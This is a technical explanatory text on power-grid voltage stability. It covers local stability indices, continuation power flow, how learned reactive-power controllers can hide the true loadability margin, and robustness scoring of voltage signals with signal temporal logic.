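The index s reaches zero when a 1% rise in current brings a 1% fall in voltage, so that drawing more current delivers no more apparent power. In the example, s is 0.89 at 60% of the maximum load, 0.75 at 80% and still 0.48 at 95%, before falling to zero over the last 5%. It is therefore good for detecting the maximum load but a poor measure of the distance to it. It is also sensitive to noise because it depends on small differences between readings.

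The fourth family uses the behaviour of tap changers. A tap changer is a switch that alters a transformer's turns ratio in small steps to keep the customers' voltage within a band. When the voltage is low, it lowers the ratio r, which should raise the voltage V₂ on the customers' side. But higher voltage also restores the customers' demand, and the extra current lowers the voltage on the transmission lines. If many transformers do this on a weak grid, the combined effect can outweigh the benefit of each step. Vournas and Van Cutsem turned this into a test called LIVES (local identification of voltage emergency situations). The situation is stable while

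ΔV₂ / Δr < 0

that is, while lowering the ratio raises the voltage. To filter out noise, their practical version averages V₂ over one tapping period, typically about ten seconds. It raises an alarm if the average stays below its value at the last tap change for a full period.

They simulated the loss of one line in a model of the Nordic grid under heavy load. The first alarm came at 54 seconds and the collapse at 102. With 240 MW less load, the first alarm came at 753 seconds, 72 seconds before the collapse. With the load reduced by another 30 MW, the grid survived and no alarm sounded.

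### Early warning and emergency action

Hagmar and colleagues sort the families by use, into early warning and emergency action. Early-warning methods tell operators how much load they can still add, while there is time to reschedule generation. Emergency methods detect that instability has begun and trigger a response within seconds, such as disconnecting customers.

| Family | Measurements | Suits | Main weakness |
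|---|---|---|---|
| Thévenin | Voltage and current at one bus, over a window | Early warning | Unreliable just after a disturbance |
| Line | Both ends of a line | Both, in most cases | Depends on line data and a communication link |
| Sensitivity | Small changes at one bus or line | Emergency action | Noise; no usable distance |
| LIVES | Voltage at a transformer with a tap changer | Emergency action | Gives an alarm, not a margin |

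In *Improved Thévenin equivalent methods for real-time voltage stability assessment*, Perez, Jóhannsson and colleagues (2016) suggest using the Thévenin margin for early warning and sensitivities calculated from grid-wide measurements as the signal to act. In their simulation of a Nordic collapse, the margin shrank gradually, which gave early notice. It was down to 1% of the maximum power by the time the sensitivities changed sign.

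An index can also trigger the action directly. In a ten-bus simulation by Gong and colleagues, the loss of one line lowered the index at two load buses to below 0.1, and tap changes then reduced both indices to zero at 40 seconds. Blocking the tap changer when the index reached 0.05 prevented voltage collapse. The US research institute EPRI has designed a scheme that disconnects load when a locally estimated Thévenin margin falls below a preset threshold.

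LIVES gave more modest results when Nordberg (2025), in *Efficiency of blocking OLTC automation, and its impact on LTVS*, tested it in the Swedish operator Svenska kraftnät's grid model, with several faults in succession at peak load. Without intervention, the voltage collapsed after 467 seconds. Blocking tap changers when LIVES raised an alarm delayed the collapse by 61 seconds, and returning them to their previous position delayed it by 122 seconds. Nordberg concludes that the method can't save an unstable system by itself but might reduce the need to disconnect customers. LIVES also raised some false alarms in stable systems, which the 2008 tests had not shown.

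All of these studies are simulations. Hagmar and colleagues found in 2018 that operators rarely used local indices and had published very little about using them. They attributed this mainly to doubts about robustness, which matters more than speed because a blackout does far more harm than a slow calculation. A few studies use field recordings. *Voltage stability analysis of a wind hub using Thévenin equivalent models* (Faris, Chow and colleagues, 2017) estimates equivalents from measurements at a wind hub of about 600 MW, and Abdelkader used data from the terminals of a wind farm. Such recordings can be used to check whether an equivalent fits normal operation, but they rarely include a collapse, which is needed to check whether the margin was right.

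### Grids with many inverters

Solar plants, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, electronic converters whose software determines how they respond to voltage changes. *Voltage Stability of Inverter-Based Systems* (2025) finds that this software affects the voltage margin. For a common type of inverter that synchronises to the grid's voltage, the reactive power setpoint was the most effective parameter for improving the margin under high active load. The paper also finds that fast electrical dynamics in the lines had no effect on this form of collapse, so engineers can keep the simple line models behind the formulas above.

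The steady-state assumption is harder to defend in the first seconds after a fault. *Criteria-Aware EMT-Based Short-Term Voltage Performance Index for Dynamic Assessment* (2026) argues that phasor measures alone cannot capture how inverters respond, and scores the simulated voltage waveform instead. *Power Margin Ratio* (2026) uses a steady-state power calculation but makes the result depend on the type of inverter control. Both methods need information about the inverter controls, which a PMU at the load bus does not provide.

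### The false reading while a controller holds the voltage

We now add a reactive power source to the example bus, with a learned controller that holds the voltage magnitude at exactly 1.0 pu. As the load rises from 1.2 to 1.6 pu, the source's output rises from 0.18 to 0.33 pu. The current increases but the voltage magnitude does not fall, just as on a grid with zero impedance. An estimator that works from magnitudes therefore gives a Zth of zero, so the ratio is also zero and the calculated maximum load is infinite.

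The real limit is finite because the device has a maximum output. Predicting the load at which the device reaches that maximum requires a model of both the network and the device. If this happens at a load of 1.6 pu and the device then behaves like a fixed capacitor, as many such devices do, the maximum load is 2.18 pu and the margin is 0.58 pu. The measurements reflect this change in behavior after the next few changes in load, and the ratio jumps from 0 to 0.44. The table shows the effect on three indices at the same load of 1.6 pu.

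| Index | Value at collapse | No controller | Voltage held at 1.0 pu | Just after the device runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thévenin ratio, from magnitudes | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Sensitivity s | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Line index L | about 1 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The line index also overstates the margin, but it keeps rising with the load because it uses the power flowing through the line. LIVES does not start its test until the customers' voltage leaves its band, so it gives no warning while the controller keeps the voltage within that band. It also assumes that tap changers follow their usual rule, but a learned policy that sets the taps, as Chubu Electric's models can, may change them for another reason.

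An estimator that uses full phasors makes a smaller error, because the voltage's angle relative to the source still changes when its magnitude is constant. With the two loads above, least squares returns an impedance of the correct magnitude, 0.25 pu, but with a resistance of −0.09 pu, and a maximum load of about 2.7 pu instead of 2.18. Wires and transformers can't have negative resistance, so a negative estimate is a useful warning that a controller may have been active or the grid may have changed during the window.

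Methods based on a network model include the same behaviour by design. Perez and colleagues represent a generator that is regulating its voltage as a source with zero impedance. When a limiter caps the generator's field current to stop it overheating, they add the generator's own reactance to the calculation, and the margin drops. They improve the method by making that switch as soon as the current exceeds the limit, before the limiter acts, which gave an earlier warning in the simulated collapse.

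A learned policy complicates the estimate because it doesn't have to hold the voltage exactly. It might let the voltage sag a little and then switch in a capacitor. Between switchings the estimator measures the grid's impedance, but at each switching the voltage jumps up as the load rises, which looks like a negative impedance. Retraining can therefore change the index by changing when the policy switches, even if the grid stays the same.

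An operator with suitable measurements can compute any of these indices before and after a policy update, without access to the policy's weights and without querying it. The indices can still be wrong, because they describe how the plant and controller respond together to small changes now, while the maximum load depends on how they will respond once the controller can provide no more support. The jump in the ratio also comes late, which shortens the warning time.

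Moving the current measurement to the grid side of the device helps if the device is at the same bus. The PMU then records the current that flows through Zth, and the two-sample formula again gives exactly 0.25j. The maximum load estimated at 1.2 pu is then 2.33 pu, which is still somewhat high because the formula assumes that the device's output will keep growing in proportion to the load. This fix doesn't work for a policy that coordinates devices across a whole feeder, because there is no single place to put the instrument.

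The other remedy is to measure what the controller has left. Adewole and Tzoneva, in *Wide Area Voltage Stability Assessment Based on Generator-Derived Indices*, calculate for each generator

reserve = (1 − I / I_max) × 100%

where I is the current in the generator's field or stator winding and I_max is its value at the point of collapse. They avoid the manufacturer's rating because not all of the rated reactive power is available at that point. They ran a 39-bus model in real time with physical PMUs connected and raised the load by 7.5% every minute. The index based on stator current followed the changes most consistently. The same subtraction works for a battery inverter or a bank of capacitors under a neural network, and it falls steadily while the voltage stays at 1.0 pu. Turning the remaining reserve into megawatts of load, however, requires a model of the network.

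## Computing how much more load the network can carry

An engineer with a model of the network can increase the simulated load until the network no longer has a steady state. The load added by that point is the loadability margin for the stated pattern of load growth. The model can include a controller's limits from the start, whereas local measurements don't show those limits until the controller reaches them.

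### The power-voltage curve

A power flow calculation finds the voltage at every bus for a given set of loads and generator outputs. Repeating it at rising loads and plotting the voltage at one bus gives the power-voltage curve. For the line used earlier, with a source at 1.0 pu, a reactance of 0.25 pu and a load P that draws no reactive power, the curve is

V⁴ − V² + (0.25 P)² = 0

At a load of 1.6 pu, this has two voltage solutions, 0.894 and 0.447 pu. Grids normally run at the higher one. As the load rises, the two solutions converge until they meet at the tip of the curve, where the load is 2.0 pu and the voltage is 0.707 pu. Beyond the tip, the line cannot deliver the power demanded at any voltage. The margin from a load of 1.2 pu is 0.8 pu, as before.

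A whole network has two equations for most buses, one for active and one for reactive power. Engineers write them as F(x, λ) = 0, where x lists the unknown voltages and angles and λ is a number that scales the added load. The load at each bus rises by its own increment per unit of λ, and a rule determines which generators supply the extra power. The margin in megawatts is the rise in λ up to the tip, multiplied by the total demand that one unit of λ adds.

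Software usually solves these equations with Newton's method, which starts from a guess and improves it using the Jacobian, a matrix showing how much each equation changes with each unknown. At the tip, the Jacobian becomes singular (it has no inverse) and Newton's method is prone to diverge, as the benchmark dataset *PFΔ* (2025) notes. Raising the load until the software fails therefore gives only a rough estimate of the margin, because the solver may fail at a lower load than the grid would.

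### Continuation power flow, step by step

Continuation power flow follows the curve up to its tip and around it. On the example line, starting from 1.2 pu, it works like this:

1. **Predict.** At 1.2 pu the voltage is 0.949 pu and the curve falls by 0.099 pu of voltage per unit of load. Following that slope to a load of 1.6 pu gives a predicted voltage of 0.909 pu.
2. **Correct.** Newton's method starts from the prediction, holds the load at 1.6 pu and finds the true voltage, 0.894 pu.
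3. **Change parameter near the tip.** Another step of 0.5 pu would ask for a load of 2.1 pu, which has no solution. The program instead fixes the voltage and solves for the load. At 0.8 pu the load is 1.92 pu, at 0.7 pu it is just under 2.00, and at 0.6 pu it is back to 1.92. The tip lies between the first and last of these points.

In a large network the program can fix whichever bus voltage is changing fastest. It can also fix the distance travelled along the curve and solve for load and voltage together. *A Diffusion-based Generative Machine Learning Paradigm for Dynamic Contingency Screening* (2025) describes two versions of this second option, arc length and pseudo arc length. *A Holomorphic Embedding Based Continuation Method for Identifying Multiple Power Flow Solutions* (2019) uses the predictor and corrector only around singular points and a faster approximation on smooth stretches.

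Once the load begins to fall, the program can locate the tip precisely. In *Loadability Assessment for Large-Load Integration*, Huang and Weng (2026) do this by solving the power flow equations together with the condition that the Jacobian is singular. They warn that the program must also check that it has not skipped an earlier maximum, since the curve turned several times in one of their 118-bus cases.

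Speed used to limit the continuation method, which Rizvi, Kundu and Srivastava (2020), in *Hybrid Voltage Stability and Security Assessment using Synchrophasors*, considered better suited to planning than to real-time monitoring. In Huang and Weng's laptop tests on one set of 118-bus scenarios, an ordinary version took a median of 3.3 seconds, while their version took 0.15 seconds by reusing pieces of curves from earlier calculations. A neural network chooses which piece to use as a guide, and the program returns to ordinary continuation if none is suitable. Every accepted point still has to satisfy the present power flow equations, so a poor choice by the neural network mostly slows the calculation. The timings exclude training and building the database, and their version does not yet handle generators that reach their reactive limits.

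### Two cheaper indices

The L-index needs no curve tracing. It compares the voltage V_i at each load bus with the voltage E_i that the bus would have if no load drew any current:

L = max over load buses of | (E_i − V_i) / V_i |

The software calculates every E_i from the generator voltages and a matrix describing the network's connections. For a single line, L equals the ratio from the impedance-matching rule, so it reaches 1 at the tip. Washington State University's *L-Index Based*, a short reading list, describes a version that uses PMU data from the whole system and assumes the measurements are enough to determine the voltage at every bus.

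L is faster to compute but less exact. Cui and Wang (2018) explain in *Counterexample to Equivalent Nodal Analysis for Voltage Stability Assessment* that L reaches 1 at collapse only if E_i and the impedance between the bus and the generators stay constant as the load rises. In a real network that impedance depends on the currents at other buses, so a value of 1 is neither necessary nor sufficient for instability.

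They also refute a rival index that its inventor had presented as exact. In their two-bus example, the source holds its voltage constant, so equipment connected there cannot affect what the load receives. Collapse occurs when the load impedance falls to 0.33 pu, but with a shunt device added at the source, the rival index predicts collapse at 1.05 pu. *A Generalized Index for Static Voltage Stability of Unbalanced Polyphase Power Systems* (2018) extends the L-index to unbalanced networks and to loads that vary with voltage.

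The other index is the smallest singular value of the Jacobian, written σ. It measures how close the matrix is to being singular. If σ is small, a small change in load can cause a large change in voltage. On the example line, σ is 4.0 with no load, 2.46 at 1.2 pu, 1.69 at 1.6 pu and 0.80 at 1.9 pu, and it reaches zero at the maximum load of 2.0 pu. At 95% of the maximum load, σ is therefore still a fifth of its no-load value.

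Larger networks show the same late drop. *Voltage Stability Assessment with Path-Coupled Load Growth and Corrective Generator Response* (Shan, 2026) traced an ordinary continuation on a 30-bus system and found that σ stayed fairly high for most of the path and fell sharply only near the end. On a 118-bus system, adjusting the generators raised the loadability margin by 2.4% but σ by only 0.03%. Both indices are useful for ranking cases quickly, but neither gives a distance in megawatts.

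### The pattern of growth

The assumed pattern of growth can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. Shan compared three assumptions on standard test systems. In the first, all loads and generators grow in proportion. In the second, load grows wherever it reduces σ fastest, and each generator supplies a fixed share of the extra active power. In the third, load also grows in the most harmful way, but the generators adjust their active and reactive power at every step to counter it. The table gives the load added before collapse, in per unit.

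| Test system | Proportional growth | Harmful growth, fixed shares | Harmful growth, generators respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 3.68 | 1.01 | 1.43 |
| 30 buses | 5.86 | 1.38 | 3.57 |
| 39 buses | 9.56 | 7.16 | 32.70 |
| 118 buses | 4.34 | 0.46 | 4.07 |
| 300 buses | 3.11 | 0.20 | 2.54 |

On the 118-bus system, the harmful pattern uses up the margin after about a ninth of the added load that proportional growth would allow. The proportional figures can also be too high because they can assume more output than the generators are allowed to produce. On the 30-bus system, proportional growth ended with two generators at 271 and 195 MW, above their limits of 240 and 165 MW.

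The last column is closer to a best-response margin than to a policy margin, because at each step Shan's method picks the generator adjustment that improves σ most, and an installed controller may not do that. The method looks only one step ahead, so the load pattern may not be the worst overall and the response may not be the best. To get a policy margin, an operator with a learned controller would have to replace the optimised response with the actions the controller would take.

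Each outage also needs its own curve. If the example's 0.25 pu reactance consists of two equal lines in parallel, losing one doubles it to 0.5 pu. The maximum load halves to 1.0 pu, so the margin at a load of 1.2 pu becomes −0.2 pu.

### Generators that run out of reactive power

The margin can drop sharply when a generator reaches its reactive limit, as the test by Begovic and colleagues showed. Until then, power flow software treats the voltage at the generator's bus as known and the generator's reactive power as unknown. At the limit, the software fixes the reactive power and lets the voltage fall. In a nine-bus case from Rizvi and colleagues, the impedance ratio at one bus jumped from 0.7 to more than 0.9 when a generator's reserve ran out.

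To anticipate the jump, Rizvi and colleagues fit a quadratic curve to each generator's recent reserve as a function of the total reactive load, and extend the curve to find the load at which the reserve will reach zero. They then recalculate the index as if the generators nearest to their limits had already reached them, and combine the result with the present index. They checked the method against continuation power flow on 528 simulated outages. It identified 65 of the 69 critical outages and wrongly flagged 13 of the other 459.

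The forecast assumes that a generator will keep responding as it has recently. This is reasonable for a fixed voltage regulator, but a neural network may behave differently at a load it has not yet encountered. After retraining, the recent data also come from a policy that is no longer installed.

### Putting the policy into the power flow

A learned controller can enter the calculation directly. At each load step, the network must satisfy the power flow equations while the devices follow the policy:

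F(x, λ, u) = 0 and u = π(m)

Here u is the list of device settings, π is the policy, and m is the list of measurements the policy would receive at that state and load. One way to solve the pair is to solve the power flow with the current settings, query the policy with the resulting measurements, and repeat until the settings stop changing. This requires only query access to the policy.

Alternatively, Newton's method can solve both together, using the combined Jacobian

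∂F/∂x + (∂F/∂u)(∂π/∂x)

The last factor shows how the policy's output changes with the state. The program can calculate it from the policy's weights or estimate it by running the policy on slightly different inputs. The tip of the closed-loop curve is where this combined matrix becomes singular, and the load there may be very different from the load at the tip without control.

Alternating between a neural network and a set of physical equations does not always converge. In *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network*, Rahman, Qin and Kekatos (2026) address a closely related problem, in which a neural network predicts grid voltages instead of control actions and is applied repeatedly to find the state after a line outage. They derive conditions that guarantee convergence and a way to certify that a given network meets them. On a 118-bus system, the conditions held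 for every outage tested, and a few repetitions gave accurate results.

### The example line with a controller

Suppose the device that held the example bus at 1.0 pu can inject up to 0.5 pu of reactive power, and that its learned policy reads the load and injects just enough. For this line the required amount is

q = 4 − √(16 − P²), up to a maximum of 0.5

At a load of 1.2 pu the policy injects 0.18 pu. It reaches its maximum at a load of 1.94 pu. If the device then keeps injecting 0.5 pu whatever the voltage, the voltage follows the upper solution of

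V⁴ − (1 + 0.5q) V² + 0.0625 (P² + q²) = 0

This solution exists up to a load of 2√(1 + q), which is 2.45 pu for q = 0.5. The voltage stays at 1.0 pu until the load reaches 1.94 pu, then falls to 0.95 pu at a load of 2.18 pu and 0.79 pu at 2.45 pu, where the system collapses. The table compares this policy with some alternatives.

| Control at the load bus | Device reaches its limit at | Voltage falls below 0.95 pu at | Collapse at | Margin to collapse from 1.2 pu |
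|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.19 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| Policy with up to 0.5 pu | 1.94 | 2.18 | 2.45 | 1.25 |
| Same policy, but the device acts as a fixed capacitor once at its limit | 1.94 | 2.11 | 2.29 | 1.09 |
| Retrained policy that uses only 0.3 pu | 1.52 | 1.87 | 2.28 | 1.08 |
| Unlimited reactive power | never | never | 4.00 | 2.80 |

Assuming unlimited reactive power more than doubles the calculated margin, because it lets the device supply 4 pu at the tip, eight times its rating. The output of a device that acts as a capacitor at its limit falls with the square of the voltage, so it gives less support when the grid needs more, which removes 0.16 pu of margin.

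If the operating limit is a voltage of 0.95 pu instead of collapse, the policy's margin is 0.98 pu. Without control, the voltage at a load of 1.2 pu is already just below that limit. The policy's benefit also depends on the state of the network. After one of the two parallel lines is lost, the policy keeps the load of 1.2 pu feasible and holds the voltage at 1.0 pu by injecting 0.4 pu. But collapse then occurs at a load of 1.41 pu, so the margin to collapse is only 0.21 pu, even though the voltage is the same as before the outage.

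A larger device would leave even less warning. A device with a limit of 2 pu would reach that limit at a load of 3.46 pu, which is also the maximum load the network can carry at that output, so the voltage would stay at 1.0 pu until collapse.

*Voltage Stability of Inverter-Based Systems* shows how ordinary control settings change the margin of a single inverter feeding power into a grid. For a grid-forming inverter, which behaves like a controlled voltage source, a solution exists up to an active power setpoint of 1.495 pu, so the margin from a setpoint of 1 pu is 0.495 pu. According to the paper's sensitivities, raising one voltage-controller gain by 0.01 adds about 0.03 pu to this margin, with no change to the grid.

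For a grid-following inverter, which synchronises to the grid's voltage, the calculated margin is 9.10 pu. Raising the reactive power setpoint from 0.5 to 0.7 pu increases the margin to about 9.36 pu. The calculations for the two inverter types use different parameters, so they do not show which type is safer. Inverters can usually carry only slightly more than their rated current, so a real one would reach its current limit long before its output rose tenfold. As with the unlimited device in the table, leaving out the equipment's limits can give a margin larger than the equipment could deliver.

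### When a time simulation is needed

The method above works if the policy is memoryless, meaning that its action depends only on the present measurements, and if an engineer can query it. It also assumes that the load grows slowly and that the closed loop settles at each step. If any of these conditions fails, the engineer needs a time simulation that steps the plant and the policy forward together.

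Even a memoryless policy may fail to settle. Suppose that once a second a policy on the example line reads the voltage and sets the reactive power to five times the shortfall below 1.0 pu. At a load of 1.2 pu the equations have a solution, with a voltage of 0.979 pu and an injection of 0.11 pu. But if the device starts at zero, the voltage is 0.949 pu, so the policy sets the injection to 0.26 pu. This raises the voltage to 1.019 pu, so the policy sets the injection back to zero, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. The power-voltage curve under this policy still has its tip at 2.45 pu, so the static calculation gives a comfortable margin even though the controller does not work. With a factor of three instead of five, the loop settles.

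Memory causes a different problem, because the same load can lead to different actions depending on what came before. A recurrent neural network carries information from earlier readings, and a battery can provide active power only until it runs out of charge. A delay in the device's response has a similar effect. If the load jumps from 1.2 to 2.3 pu, the final state is feasible with the full 0.5 pu of support. Until the device responds, however, it still injects only 0.18 pu, and the line's limit is below 2.2 pu. If the load draws constant power, the network's power-flow equations have no solution during that interval.

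Switching can produce more than one equilibrium at the same load. Suppose a policy connects a 0.2 pu capacitor when the voltage falls below 0.95 pu and disconnects it above 1.05 pu. At a load of 1.1 pu, the voltage is 0.958 pu with the capacitor off and 1.013 pu with it on. Neither voltage triggers a switch, so both states persist, and the grid's history determines which one it is in. A continuation program would have to track the switch position as well as the load.

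Faults push the grid away from any steady state, so a curve made of steady states cannot show whether the grid will recover. *Power System Voltage Stability Boundary* (Li, Yao and Gan, 2025) uses a model that combines the motion of the generators with the network equations to approximate the boundary between states from which the grid recovers and states from which it collapses. Its margin compares the present state's distance to that boundary with the normal operating point's distance to it, and becomes negative once the grid has crossed the boundary. The approximation is accurate only near one point on the boundary.

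In a simulated short circuit on a system with three generators and two loads, the proposed margin reached its critical value 0.175 seconds after the fault was cleared. An older index, which detects instability only when the network equations become singular, took 0.28 seconds. The grid had therefore passed the point of recovery while those equations still had a solution.

Li and colleagues also found that the type of inverter control strongly affected how long a fault could last before the voltage collapsed. The limit was 0.05 seconds with a 400 MW grid-following inverter added to the system, and 0.42 seconds with a grid-forming inverter of the same output. The test system is too small to establish the size of the effect on a real grid, but the result shows why a fault study has to include the actual controls.

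### Learned estimators of the margin

A neural network can also replace the calculation. An engineer runs continuation power flow on thousands of simulated states, records the margin for each, and trains the network to predict the margin from measurements. Each prediction then takes a fraction of a second. Researchers have tried decision trees, regression trees and neural networks for this. Rizvi and colleagues consider the lack of labelled data from real grids a major weakness because it leads to overly optimistic results.

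Much of the recent work predicts voltages or whether the system is stable, which are easier to check than a margin. It deals mainly with topology changes (lines going in and out of service). *Admittance Sensitivity-Informed Modular GP for Scalable Topology-Adaptive Power-Flow Learning* (2026) tested predictions with up to three elements out of service, in combinations not seen in training. Errors in voltage magnitude stayed below 0.002 pu. The typical error in voltage angle grew with the number of outages and the size of the grid, reaching 4.87 degrees on a 300-bus system.

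The angle error could matter more than the voltage error when a controller is active. On the example line, the voltage magnitude is the same for every load up to 1.94 pu. The angle changes with load, and a 5-degree error corresponds to about 0.33 pu of load, more than a quarter of the 1.25 pu margin.

Errors may also be largest where the margin is smallest. In one test in *Meta-model Neural Process for Probabilistic Power Flow under Varying N-1 System Topologies* (2025), the largest voltage error came from the outage that pushed voltages below their permitted range. That error was 3.9% in one case and 0.47% in another. The larger error is most of the 5% band that operators typically allow. *PFΔ* supplies training and test cases close to the tip, which ordinary datasets may lack.

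Some methods try to detect topology changes from the data. *Adaptive Spatial-Temporal Graph Learning-Enabled Short-Term Voltage Stability Assessment against Time-Varying Topological Conditions* (2026) learns a representation of the network that adapts without taking the list of in-service lines as input. This can work because losing a line immediately changes the voltages and flows.

A change of policy may not show up in the measurements. In the table above, the original policy and the retrained one that uses only 0.3 pu both inject 0.18 pu at a load of 1.2, so all measurements at that load are identical. An estimator trained on the original policy would predict a margin of 1.25 pu for both, but the true margin after retraining is 1.08 pu. More training data from the original policy would not correct this error.

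The remedy is to recalculate the margins with the new weights and retrain the estimator, or to give the estimator information about the policy as an input. Relabelling 10,000 cases for a 118-bus system would take about nine hours on one machine, plus the time to query the policy, based on Huang and Weng's median of 3.3 seconds per case for ordinary continuation. Until then, the operator can run the continuation directly for the present state and the most important outages. After retraining, held-out cases can provide an error bound for the estimator, provided they also come from the new policy.

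## Scoring a trajectory against a temporal specification

The margins so far measure how far a grid is from a limit at one moment, but many operating limits also involve time, such as a relay's delay or the 30 seconds before Europe's incident classification counts an overvoltage. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for writing such requirements on measured signals. An engineer can compare a recorded signal with an STL requirement to calculate a robustness degree, a signed number that measures by how much the signal satisfies or violates the requirement.

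### From sentences to formulas

The simplest STL formula is a predicate, a condition of the form f(x) ≥ 0 that is either true or false at each instant. For example, "the voltage is at least 0.95 pu" becomes V − 0.95 ≥ 0. Longer formulas combine predicates using "not", "and", "or" and three temporal operators. Below, φ and ψ stand for any formulas, and a and b are times in seconds, counted from the instant when the formula applies.

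- always(a, b) φ is true if φ holds at every instant from a to b seconds ahead.
- eventually(a, b) φ is true if φ holds at some instant in that window.
- φ until(a, b) ψ is true if ψ holds at some instant in that window and φ holds from now until then.

The only basic operators are "not", "and" and "until". "Eventually φ" is short for "true until φ", and "always φ" is short for "not eventually not φ".

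The operators can be nested. The 30-second rule for overvoltage becomes

always eventually(0, 30) V ≤ 1.1

A temporal specification might require that the voltage never stay above 1.1 pu for a full 30 seconds. A 16-second excursion like Spain's satisfies this requirement even if it ends in a blackout, because zero volts is also below 1.1 pu. A useful specification would also need a lower limit.

Maler and Ničković, who introduced STL in 2004, give an example in which a signal x must always stay between −6 and 6. Whenever a trigger rises, x must also come within 1 of zero in at most 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. The second requirement combines the operators as "eventually(0, 600) always(0, 300)". A grid engineer could use the same pattern to require the voltage to settle near its target after a capacitor switches.

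### From true or false to a number

Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, define the robustness degree of a recorded signal that satisfies a requirement as its distance to the nearest signal that violates the requirement. If the recorded signal violates the requirement, its robustness degree is minus the distance to the nearest signal that satisfies it. The distance between two signals is the largest gap between them at any instant.

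It is usually impossible to write down the set of all violating signals, so Fainekos and Pappas also give a recursive calculation that works directly on the recorded signal. Donzé and Maler restate it for STL in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*. The term "robustness degree" now commonly refers to the calculated number too, and many papers call that number the score. The table gives the rules, where ρ(φ, t) is the score of formula φ at time t.

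| Formula | Score at time t |
|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | f(x(t)) |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| always(a, b) φ | the smallest ρ(φ, s) for s from t + a to t + b |
| eventually(a, b) φ | the largest ρ(φ, s) for s from t + a to t + b |
| φ until(a, b) ψ | for each s from t + a to t + b, take the smaller of ρ(ψ, s) and the lowest ρ(φ, r) for r from t to s; the score is the largest of these results |

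A positive score means that the signal satisfies the formula and a negative score means that it violates it. Zero is inconclusive.

### A voltage dip, step by step

Suppose a meter records voltages of 1.00, 0.97, 0.93, 0.96 and 0.98 pu, one second apart, and the requirement is "always at least 0.95 pu". The predicate's score at each reading is the voltage minus 0.95. The "always" rule takes the smallest of the five scores, which is −0.02, so the signal violates the requirement by 0.02 pu.

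The second requirement allows short dips. At each of the first three steps, the voltage must be at least 0.95 pu or recover to it within two seconds. As a formula, this is

always(0, 2) eventually(0, 2) V ≥ 0.95

For each of the first three steps, the "eventually" rule takes the largest predicate score among that reading and the next two.

| Time (s) | Voltage (pu) | V − 0.95 | Largest over this and the next two readings |
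|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| 1 | 0.97 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| 2 | 0.93 | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| 3 | 0.96 | +0.01 | not needed |
| 4 | 0.98 | +0.03 | not needed |

The "always" rule then takes the smallest number in the last column, so the score is +0.02. The same recording violates the first requirement and satisfies the second.

The two nested windows last two seconds each, so the calculation needs four seconds of data. In general, the start times of nested windows add, and so do the end times (Han, Li and Yin, 2026, *Model predictive online monitoring of dynamical systems for nested signal temporal logic*). Until the last window closes, an operator can only forecast the score.

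Scoring "until" takes one more step. Suppose that, from the bottom of the dip at 2 seconds, the voltage must stay at or above 0.90 pu until it reaches 0.97 pu, within two seconds. The scores for reaching 0.97 pu are −0.04, −0.01 and +0.01 at the three remaining readings. The lowest score for staying at or above 0.90 pu, up to each reading, is +0.03. The smaller number in each pair is −0.04, −0.01 and +0.01, and the score for "until" is the largest of these, +0.01.

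Papers disagree on whether the first condition of "until" must still hold at the instant when the second becomes true. The rule above requires it, following *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, 2013). An example in *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (Koll, Rosulek and Abbas, 2026) shows that the choice can reverse a verdict. The signal x is 3, 11, −2 and −3 at 0, 5, 7 and 10 seconds, and it must stay at or above 0 until it is below 10 at some time between 4 and 9 seconds. Koll and colleagues stop checking the first condition just before the second becomes true, and get a score of +3. If the first condition must also hold at that instant, the score is −1, because x is already negative when it is next below 10, at 7 seconds.

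### What the number guarantees

If a signal has a score of r, any other signal that differs from it by less than |r| at every instant gets the same verdict. In the second requirement above, r is 0.02 pu. If every reading is lowered by 0.019 pu, the signal still satisfies the requirement. If every reading is lowered by 0.021 pu, the reading at 1 second and the two after it become 0.949, 0.909 and 0.939, so the signal violates the requirement because it does not recover within two seconds of the step at 1 second.

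The guarantee also limits the effect of measurement error. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-Time Systems* (Das, Monir and colleagues, 2026) proves that the score changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the signal. For limits such as V ≥ 0.95 the multiple is 1, so a sensor error of 0.002 pu changes the score by at most 0.002.

The recursive calculation can understate the true distance but never overstates it. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that is constantly 0 and must always lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the two ranges cover −2 to 2, so the true distance to a violation is 2. The calculation measures the distance to the nearest edge of each range separately, gets 1 both times, and returns 1. The calculated score is exact when the signal satisfies a formula built only from "and" and "always", such as the simple safety requirement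 "always between 0.95 and 1.05 pu".

The guarantee covers only the recorded instants. A relay with a 50-millisecond delay could trip between two readings taken one second apart. Fainekos and Pappas extend the verdict to the continuous signal, but only if the engineer can show that between readings the signal cannot move further than the score, and that the readings are frequent enough for the formula's time windows.

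### What the score leaves out

The minimum and maximum each select one reading and ignore the rest. A one-second dip to 0.93 pu and an hour at 0.93 pu both score −0.02 against "always at least 0.95". "Eventually" ignores the bad readings. If the dip in the example had reached 0.50 pu instead of 0.93 pu, the score for the second requirement would still be +0.02 if the voltage recovered just as quickly. Adding "and always at least 0.90" to that requirement lowers the score for the deeper dip to −0.40 and leaves the score for the original dip at +0.02.

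Scores are also hard to compare when a formula combines quantities with different units. Suppose the voltage is 0.97 pu with a lower limit of 0.95, and the frequency is 49.86 Hz with a lower limit of 49.80. The scores are 0.02 and 0.06, and "and" returns the smaller one, which is the voltage score. On a 400 kV network, the same voltage margin is 8 kV, so if voltage is measured in kilovolts, "and" returns the frequency score instead. Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* that such a mixed score has no direct physical meaning, and suggest dividing each quantity by its known operating range.

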